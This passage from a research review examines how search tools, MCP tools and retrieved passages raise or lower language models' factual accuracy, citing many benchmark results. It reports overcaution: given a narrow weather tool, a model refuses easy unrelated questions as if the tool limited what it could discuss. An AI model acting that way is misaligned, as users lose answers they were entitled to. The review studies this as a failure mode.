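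With the useless tools, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 14 points, and its score for identifying the supporting sentences dropped from 48.3 to 17.4 out of 100. It seems to have depended on the search tool even though it already had the text.

The main reason to give a chat assistant a search engine is to let it find facts it lacks, and neither test covers this. The arithmetic problems need no outside facts. When a model can't answer unaided, a tool can help far more than it could in these tests, and a loss of a few points matters less. For example, retrieval more than doubled Qwen-2.5-7B's factual score in *KNOWMT-BENCH*, even after any loss from having to use the passages.

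In other reasoning tests too, the effect of tools depends on what the model can do without them. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models that could use code to work through long symbolic problems. Without code, their accuracy on the next step was 0–0.4%, even with the earlier steps still in the input. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that tools lowered accuracy on mathematics by 4.1 points for Qwen3-30B, but raised it by 4.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 10.5 points for a Qwen3 model specialized in coding. So tool use doesn't lower every model's accuracy, even in mathematics, and the loss may depend on how well a model's training prepared it for the tool.

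### A gate that makes the model keep working

Since the models often stopped calculating too soon, Zhang and colleagues added a small classifier. When the model is about to give its final answer, the classifier estimates the chance that another step would help. If that chance is at least 5%, the model has to make another tool call. A second version also makes the model first explain in words what it needs to calculate.

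On the half of the arithmetic problems reserved for testing, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. The version with an explanation raised it to 74.9%, closing about three-quarters of the gap to plain reasoning (82.6%). The better version closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

On HotpotQA, the gate recovered 49% of the gap for Qwen3-4B, none of it for Qwen3-32B and 86% for GPT-4.1-mini. The gap for GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.78 points, so recovering 86% of it means about six more correct answers out of 895.

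The extra improvement from explaining the calculation in words suggests that the tool instructions had suppressed useful reasoning. No version of the gate beat plain reasoning on any of the six combinations of test and model, so the simplest remedy for these problems is to remove the tools. That isn't possible in advance in a real conversation, because the user's next question is unknown.

### Factual questions with an unneeded tool

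Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to factual conversation in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They asked six models 500 easy questions in ten subjects, such as the capital of Australia or the planet closest to the Sun. In one condition, the model also had a narrow tool from the same subject that couldn't answer the question. For instance, a model with a current-weather tool might be asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The model was not told to use or avoid the tool.

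The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding an instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Share of questions with a call | Correct, with tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
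| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Unnecessary calls can't explain most of this loss. Flash-Lite failed 76.6% of the questions but called the tool on only 7.8%, so it failed at least 68.8% without making a call. On one question, it correctly named an anemometer when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when it had the weather tool. It apparently treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss.

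Such a reply is unhelpful but not false. Paturi and colleagues count only correct answers, so their results don't show whether the models made more false statements. A test that scores only accuracy would show a large drop here, while one that counts hallucinations might show no increase.

An earlier tool call in the same conversation helped some models and hurt others. Overall, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but lost 232 others. Llama improved from 38.0% to 65.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro got slightly worse.

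The added instruction raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%. Paturi and colleagues warn that the instruction can discourage necessary calls. On questions that required the tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. The average over all six models on these questions still rose from 79.7% to 88.2%, mainly because Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%.

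These tools were deliberately narrow. A model could answer nearly all of the questions with a general web search engine, so it is less likely to treat that tool as a limit on what it can answer. The result applies more directly to a shop's or an airline's assistant, which may have only a few specialized tools.

### Tools supplied through the Model Context Protocol

Many assistants now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A developer can put a database, calendar or search engine behind an MCP server, and any compatible assistant can use it.

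*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models with and without MCP tools and found that the tools lowered performance by an average of 9.5%, relative to the score without them. The average decline was 1.4% on what the paper calls knowledge comprehension, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on writing code. Some scores rose, including GPT-4's accuracy on one mathematics test, which went from 39% to 65%.

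The small decline on knowledge tasks is weak evidence about factual accuracy, because those tasks come from HellaSwag. It asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a video caption or a how-to article, and looking things up helps little with that. Song and colleagues also told the models to use the tools, and they analyzed only the attempts in which a model made a call. If the scores without tools cover every task, the scores with and without tools are for different sets of questions.

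Song and colleagues also tested whether models call a tool when they need one, using 160 prompts about things like today's weather or obscure companies. In the first turn, GPT-4 made a suitable call for 10% of the prompts and Claude 4 for 38%. After a follow-up message, these rates rose to 34% and 86%. Song and colleagues describe this as a warm-up effect, but a follow-up can also simply give the model more information or a second request. Qwen-2.5 called a tool for 53% of prompts that didn't mention tools, but for only 6% of the same prompts with an added instruction to use one, a result strange enough to cast doubt on the measurements.

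A model connected to many MCP servers may have hundreds of tools to choose from. Seeing more tool descriptions may not hurt accuracy much. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points when models saw 128 tool descriptions instead of only the relevant ones. Each condition had 31 tasks, so the drop amounts to less than one task per model. Finding the right tool can be harder when a separate search system has to select candidates first. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) attributes half of the errors it analyzed to that system returning the wrong tool, and 18% to the model misusing a tool or its parameters. Models also still struggle with tasks in personal apps. The best model in *MCP-Persona* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 50%.

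*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which tests models that operate a computer by clicking and typing, found the clearest benefit from MCP tools. Adding them raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50 steps. A correct MCP call can replace a long sequence of clicks, which leaves the model fewer chances to make a mistake. For example, installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps on screen but only one MCP call.

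## Reading search results that are incomplete, wrong or too long

A correct search call can still return poor results. The pages may be on topic but not answer the question, they may be wrong, or they may contain so much text that the model uses it less effectively. The model then has to evaluate the results before it answers.

### What counts as enough information

Search systems usually rank passages by relevance, but a relevant passage may not contain the answer. Joren and colleagues therefore sort passages by whether they provide sufficient context, which they define as enough information to give the question at least one plausible answer.

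Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two members of the team, illustrate this in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* with a question that asks which famous laboratory housed room 404, after which the "Page Not Found" error code is named. A passage that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. A passage explaining that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address or a moved page, though on the same subject, is insufficient because it mentions no laboratory.

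A sufficient passage can also be false. The story about room 404 is a popular myth, but the CERN passage still qualifies because it contains a plausible answer. The definition allows this because a live system has to judge its search results without knowing the right answer. Ambiguous passages don't qualify. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

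Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and passages by whether the passages had enough information to answer the question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels. They then used the model to label standard tests. In Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient passages. Some of the errors in such tests are therefore due to the passages, not to how the model read them.

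### Right, wrong and abstained

The next table shows how five models from 2024 did on the 115 hand-labeled questions, 63 with sufficient passages and 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
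| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Joren and colleagues deliberately made these questions hard, for example by including passages that mention the right person but not the fact the question asks for. All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient passages, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude gave wrong answers to more than a third of them.

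To find out whether passages cause wrong answers, we also need to know how the models behave without them. Joren and colleagues report that adding passages lowered the abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. A model should abstain less once it has the information it needs, so these drops alone don't establish the paradoxical loss of the ability to abstain that they describe. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a test whose answers change over time, where declining to answer without a source is reasonable.

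The results for Mistral 7B, a small model, show where the abstentions went on two sets of 500 questions:

| Mistral 7B | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musique, no passages | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique, with passages | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA, no passages | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA, with passages | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On Musique, Mistral abstained much less often when given passages, yet gave slightly fewer wrong answers. On HotpotQA, its wrong answers fell by 16 points and its abstentions barely changed. So passages made Mistral more accurate overall, even though many of them were insufficient.

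Gemma's results look much worse. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those for which retrieval fell short, which may be harder to answer anyway. Still, such a large increase almost certainly means that Gemma attempted many questions on which it would otherwise have abstained.

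### Why related passages mislead, and why they also help

Rashtchian and Juan suggest that extra context of any kind makes a model more confident. Another likely reason is that a related passage contains names, dates and numbers of the right type, and the model can mistake one for the answer. Kimi-K2's answer about Atlantis was roughly this mistake. Joren and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

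Insufficient passages can also be useful. On HotpotQA questions with insufficient passages, GPT-4o answered 59.5% correctly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 38.3% and Gemma 37.9%. Many of these answers come from knowledge learned in training, since GPT-4o got 48% of all HotpotQA questions right without any passages. Some are lucky guesses, because a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. But Joren and colleagues still found many correct answers after excluding the questions that a model could answer without passages.

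In some of these cases, the model can combine a fact from the passage with one it learned in training. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles. A model that learned the sitcom roles but not the film's cast can therefore answer only when given the passage.

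These five models are now old. Newer models seem better at reading a page that contains the answer, according to the news test described below, but they still sometimes answer from a page that doesn't.

### Passages that contradict what the model knows

A wrong passage is a different problem, because it may conflict with a correct answer the model could have given without it. Joren and colleagues mention earlier experiments on such conflicts, which swapped a name in a passage for a wrong one or had a language model write a new passage supporting the wrong name.

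Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the share of misleading passages given to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Without passages, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and Llama correctly answered 49. Yigit-Sert then re-asked each model the questions it had answered correctly, this time with three passages. The clean passages came from Wikipedia. Llama wrote the misleading ones, under instructions to contradict the right answer subtly and in a confident, encyclopedic tone. Yigit-Sert instructed both models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

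| Misleading passages | GPT-4o, share wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

For example, one model's estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain changed from about 86 billion without passages to 97 billion with two or three misleading ones. The model was either GPT-4o or Llama, but the published example doesn't specify which.

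The most surprising number is in the first row. The models failed on about two in five questions that they had just answered correctly, even though none of the passages was meant to mislead. For GPT-4o, that is 28 questions out of 74, and replacing all three passages with misleading ones added only 14 more. (The counts follow from the percentages. Llama's percentages fit 48 questions better than 49.)

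The clean passages may often have lacked the information needed to answer the question. A program picked them by matching words in the question and the right answer, then cut each one to three or four sentences, and Yigit-Sert doesn't report checking that they contained the answer. Some answers may also have been marked wrong without being false. An answer had to express the correct fact to count as right, so a reply that the passages didn't cover the question would also have been marked wrong.

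The confidence ratings support this second explanation. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.607 points higher with three misleading passages than with clean ones. On a scale from 0 to 2, a gap that large means the average was at most 0.393 with clean passages and at least 1.607 with misleading ones. So at least 17 of the 28 wrong answers with clean passages were hedged, and at least 34 of the 42 with misleading passages were neutral or assertive.

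GPT-4o's failures rose by half, from 28 to 42, but its unhedged wrong answers at least tripled, from at most 11 to at least 34. The error rates therefore understate the harm from misleading passages. The main uncertainty is in the ratings, which Yigit-Sert assigned by hand. The sample is also small. Real web pages may be less persuasive than text written to deceive, or they may repeat the same error many times.

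Relying more on its training could make a model less likely to repeat errors from misleading passages, but also less likely to use passages that correct its outdated knowledge. Search is partly meant to override what a model learned in training, and a passage alone doesn't always contain enough information to determine whether it should replace that knowledge.

### Long inputs

Search results can also be long. The best chatbot design from 2021 hallucinated more when given more passages, but those passages added new content as well as length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from that of distracting content.

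In one study, researchers took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, separated the evidence needed to solve each one from the question, and put filler between the two. In the first experiment, the filler was essays by the investor Paul Graham. To check that a model could still find the evidence, they asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

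Next, they replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not use it. Only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. The table shows the results with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change in points | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
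| Arithmetic word problems | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Coding | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

The distance between the evidence and the question doesn't fully explain the drop either. When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. They connect this to earlier work suggesting that models are trained on too few long inputs to handle distant positions well.

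Larger commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.0 points on the word problems and 1.0 on general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on general knowledge but gained 6.2 on the word problems. The Claude results are identical for two different tasks, so at least one row is probably a mistake. The experiment shows that length by itself can hurt small models, but it gives only weak evidence that it generally hurts strong ones. It also doesn't measure hallucinations in answers based on web pages, where longer results usually also contain more distracting text.

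Du and colleagues tested having the model recite the relevant evidence and then answer from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It raised GPT-4o's scores by at most 4 points on two tests of questions about documents. That gain was no larger at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, so it may come from picking out the evidence rather than from shortening the input. The method also depends on the model reciting the right evidence, because the model can't go back to the original input when it answers.

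### Same-day news in six languages

A live search can return results that are incomplete, wrong and too long all at once, whereas controlled experiments can isolate one fault at a time. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models with their developers' own web search on news from the same day. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC services and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 questions a day for each service, in the language of the articles. The resulting 2,100 questions had five options each and covered details such as the host city of peace talks or the time and place of a car crash.

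| Model | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 82.0% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
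| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 54.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Average | 91.3% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 79.3% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 88.1% |

When Suzgun and colleagues turned off search for four of the models on the English questions, accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would score 20%, but a model can often do better by inference because much of the day's news concerns people and conflicts it already knows about.

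The answer options also raised accuracy. On one later day, April 6, the models answered the same questions both ways and scored 86.9% with options and about 70 or 71% without. Replies such as "I could not find" counted as incorrect, so some of the extra failures were abstentions rather than false statements. Chatbot users rarely supply options, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

All six models did worst in Hindi. They wrote and reasoned competently in the language, but their searches tended to bring up English pages with different details. They cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions. In one example, the BBC's Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English shipping sites gave 10–12%.

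Part of the Hindi gap may come from the test's design. Suzgun and colleagues sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages. The BBC's Hindi service also ran more stories about local events, transportation and education, topics on which the models were also less accurate in other languages. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared questions on the same topics.

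### Errors in finding and errors in reading

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 errors into eight types by majority vote. These can be grouped by where the error happened:

| Where the error happened | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: no relevant page, or too little information | 581 | 38.8% |
| Finding: a related page with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Reading: all five types | 289 | 19.3% |
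| Formatting: right information but an unusable answer | 137 | 9.2% |

Failures to find the right page account for 71.5% of the errors. The 289 reading errors are only 2.3% of all 12,600 responses. In the largest group of reading errors, with 123 cases, models overrode what they had read with their own reasoning or prior beliefs. Models misunderstood the right page in only 49 cases.

The second row could count as a reading error. A related page with different details is often an insufficient passage, and a careful reader might notice that it doesn't report the figure the question asks about. The multiple-choice format didn't test this skill, because it had no option for saying that the information was missing. The sorting is also uncertain, because all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4% they gave three different labels, and a fixed order of priority determined which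 label was used.

Some of the errors are questionable for another reason. One BBC article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, and a model was marked wrong for choosing the standard figure of 4,096 kilometers, which is slightly longer.

A model may also miss a page partly for legal reasons, because its developer respects a publisher's restrictions, and better search technology wouldn't fix that. The BBC restricts automated collection of its articles, and developers comply to different degrees. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, while Claude never did. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other sites usually carried the same facts.

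Other evidence suggests that finding the right source matters. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had rated. The models did poorly at predicting the ratings even with web search. The ratings have six levels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire," so a model could recognize a false claim and still choose the wrong level.

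### False details in the question

The BBC questions were accurate, but people often misremember the news. Suzgun and colleagues therefore changed one detail in each of 100 English questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer." One altered question asks what share of Project 2025's policies the White House has begun or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The article's figure was 53%, but it came from a different organization, the Center for Progressive Reform. The project's website, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, gives the results for each model:

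| Model | Right, accurate question | Right, altered question | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

A single wrong detail lowered the models' scores by 26 to 69 points. As with unanswerable questions, a search can return something close to an answer. For example, a search for the Heritage Foundation and Project 2025 could easily find the 53% figure, and a model that matches the number to the question will overlook the wrong name.

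The scoring may exaggerate how often a user would be misled. The best reply to this question would probably be that the figure is 53% but comes from a different group. The multiple-choice format doesn't allow that reply, and a model that chose 53% would be marked wrong even if its reasoning pointed out the mistake. Claude detected 78% of the false details but chose the right option only 46% of the time. In an ordinary conversation, it could have explained the mistakes it detected. The format explains less of GPT-5's result, since GPT-5 missed 64% of the false details.

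### Withholding an answer or searching again

A system could avoid some wrong answers by refusing to answer whenever its passages are insufficient, but it would also lose some right ones. Among the hand-labeled questions, 52 had insufficient passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 5 of these correctly and 21 incorrectly, while GPT-4o answered 12 correctly and 8 incorrectly. Refusing all 52 would therefore improve GPT-4o's results only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

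Joren and colleagues tried a more selective method, which combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they generated 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct. A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

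*P*(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bc* + *ds*))

Here *c* is the model's confidence, *s* is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if not, and *a*, *b* and *d* are numbers fitted to earlier examples. The system withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set limit, which could be stricter for a hospital than for a trivia app.

Adding the sufficiency label raised the share of answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone and answering the same proportion of questions. The gain for Gemma on HotpotQA was over 10% when it answered only the questions it was surest of. On Musique, where Gemma got 18.4% right overall, the label made no difference.

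A system doesn't need to withhold an answer if another search would find the missing fact. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that uses the sufficiency check to find such facts. One component compares the passages and a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing and sends the system back to search for it. In one example, the question is which of the two most watched television season finales was longer, and by how much. The first search may identify the finales of *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but not their running times. The check then prompts a search for the running times, and the system can answer that *M\*A\*S\*H* ran 52 minutes longer.

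The system answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval on tests of factual accuracy. But the product also plans its searches and rewrites its queries, so these results don't show how much the sufficiency check contributes. They also measure only correct answers, not how often the system makes something up when it can't find the missing fact.

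### Expressing uncertainty, and training on poor passages

A system can also give an answer and tell the user how far to trust it. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) describe such a system, CERTA, in *I Don't Know*. CERTA scores how similar in meaning the question, the passage and the draft answer are to one another. It gives the model these scores, explains how to interpret them and asks it to be honest about its certainty. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 on 30 questions, each with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant passage. They report that CERTA helped identify uncertain answers and made the models less likely to agree too readily with the user.

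Only four of the 30 questions are factual, so this is very limited evidence about factual accuracy. The others concern personal preferences, moral choices and the tendency to flatter users. Similarity is also a poor measure of whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. The passage about mistyped web addresses is very similar in meaning to the question about room 404 but doesn't contain the answer. A false passage can also match a question as closely as a true one.

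Training can backfire, though it seems a more direct remedy. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages. They kept all the right answers for one version and replaced 20% of them with "I don't know" for the other two, at random in one and only where the passages were insufficient in the other. The table shows the results on Musique.

| Mistral 7B with passages | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
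|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Right answers only | 31.4% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" where passages were insufficient | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

All three versions gave more wrong answers than the original model, and even the versions trained to answer "I don't know" hardly ever did. The results on HotpotQA were similar. Fine-tuning on short answers may mainly have trained the model to give every question a short answer. Joren and colleagues also say that training was unstable, with very different results from one checkpoint to the next. They kept the checkpoint with the most right answers, which favors a model that guesses.

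An earlier method, Ret-Robust, mixes irrelevant passages into the training examples so that the model learns to ignore them. A model trained this way may still be misled by a passage that is closely related to the question but doesn't contain the answer.

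## Why small models may gain less from retrieval, or lose

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) found that passages from Wikipedia made small models less accurate overall. This is surprising because small models retain less from training than large models do, so they should have the most to gain from looking things up. Other researchers have seen large gains from retrieval in models of the same size, sometimes with the same models and question sets.

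### Known and unknown questions

Pandey's main experiment covers four models: SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Pandey also ran a smaller test on a fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B. Pandey used 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, and scored the answers by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference answer apart from capitals, punctuation and articles such as "the."

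The passages came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, cut into 500,000 pieces of 100 words. Each model answered without passages, with an ordinary search system's top-ranked passages, and with oracle retrieval, in which Pandey put a passage containing the reference answer at the top of the list. The main results cover only the 756 questions for which the sample contained such a passage.

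For each model, Pandey then split the questions into "known" ones, which the model answered correctly without passages, and "unknown" ones, which it did not. Retrieval can therefore improve accuracy only on the unknown questions and reduce it only on the known ones.

| Share answered correctly | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, ordinary retrieval | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
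| Unknown, oracle retrieval | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known, ordinary retrieval | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known, oracle retrieval | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

Even with the answer in the passage, the 7B model got only 14.6% of its unknown questions right. Ordinary retrieval also lost it 51.2% of the answers it had known, and oracle retrieval lost it 41.6%. (The 360M model got nothing right with passages, but it had known only 11 answers to begin with.)

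### The net effect

Whether retrieval pays depends on how many questions fall in each group:

net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

The 7B model knew 18.5% of the answers, so the net change in percentage points with ordinary retrieval is

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0

With oracle retrieval, the net effect is 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, or +4.2 points. The net effect of ordinary retrieval was also negative for the three smaller models, by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

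These figures seem to combine two sets of questions. The 18.5% appears to be the share of all 1,000 questions that the model knew, while the gains and losses come from the 756 that had an oracle passage. The published percentages imply that the 7B model knew 166 of those 756, or 22%. With ordinary retrieval it gained 47 right answers and lost 85, a net loss of 5.0 points. With oracle retrieval it gained 86 and lost 69, a net gain of 2.2 points. The same reconstruction for all four models gives 2,588 wrong answers with oracle retrieval, which matches the total Pandey reports. Ordinary retrieval therefore did somewhat more harm than the formula suggests, and oracle retrieval helped less.

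### How chance inflates the help and the harm

The run without passages both sorts the questions into two groups and serves as the baseline, so lucky and unlucky answers distort both groups.

Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right. It answers about 50 correctly in the first run, and we label these known and the rest unknown. If we ask all 100 again, still without passages, it will get about 25 of the known questions wrong and about 25 of the unknown ones right. Half of the known answers would appear to have been lost and half of the unknown ones gained, although neither the model nor the questions had changed.

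This bias doesn't affect the net figure, because the two errors cancel. As long as the shares and the effects come from the same questions, the net figure is the accuracy with passages minus the accuracy without them, which in the example is 50% minus 50%, or zero.

A second run without passages would show how much of the 51.2% loss of known answers is due to chance, but Pandey doesn't report one. Setting the model to give the same reply to the same prompt wouldn't fully solve this, since a small change in wording can also change an unstable answer. The net loss of 5 points is therefore better evidence of harm than the 51.2% loss.

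### A passage can contain the answer without answering the question

There is good reason to think that most of the oracle passages didn't answer the question. If so, the oracle result is weaker evidence than it seems that small models can't extract answers from text.

Pandey chose oracle passages by checking whether they contained the words of a reference answer. If the answer is "Denmark," a passage about a Danish footballer would qualify. A 2% sample of Wikipedia should contain a given article about one time in 50, yet the sample supplied an oracle passage for 75.6% of the questions. A fact stated in *k* articles has a chance of 1 − 0.98^*k* of appearing in the sample, so a typical fact would have to appear in about 70 articles to reach that level. Some famous facts do, but many of the facts in these question sets surely don't. Most of the matches are probably passages that mention the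 right name or date in some other connection. Under Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, such passages would be insufficient.

Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and reports that removing the lowest-scoring 15% changed the results by at most one point. That check is reassuring if incidental matches are rare, but if most of the passages are incidental matches, removing 15% leaves most of those matches in place.

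This affects how to interpret the errors. Asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3B model replied that it couldn't determine this from the context. Pandey counts the reply as a refusal to extract an answer that was there, but if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber and not the musical, the reply was correct. Refusals like this made up 24% of the 7B model's failures with oracle retrieval. Another 61% were replies with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which Pandey takes to mean that the model ignored it. Ignoring a passage about something else is reasonable, but the reply may still be false. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described the peninsula as a body of water.

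Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly by searching, and gave the evidence it had found to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The small model answered 74.7% correctly. This was a favorable test, because the evidence had already led one model to the answer. But the score is far above the 10.0% that Qwen2.5-1.5B got with oracle passages, and the difference in evidence is a more likely reason for the gap than the difference between the two small models.

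### The conflict with other tests

In Xie and colleagues' study of over-searching, search raised answer accuracy from 43.3% to 64.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 35.0% to 54.2% for Hermes3-3B. These were the two smallest models and gained the most, about 20 points each, compared with 10 to 14 points for the other seven.

The two studies differ in several ways. Xie and colleagues graded answers with a language model instead of by exact match, gave the models all of Wikipedia instead of 2%, and let them run up to 10 searches instead of supplying passages once. Pandey also compressed the four main models to save memory. The studies also used different questions.

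*Search-R1* (2025) offers a closer comparison. It presents a method for training models to search, and it also reports exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B before that training, with three passages supplied once from a full 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

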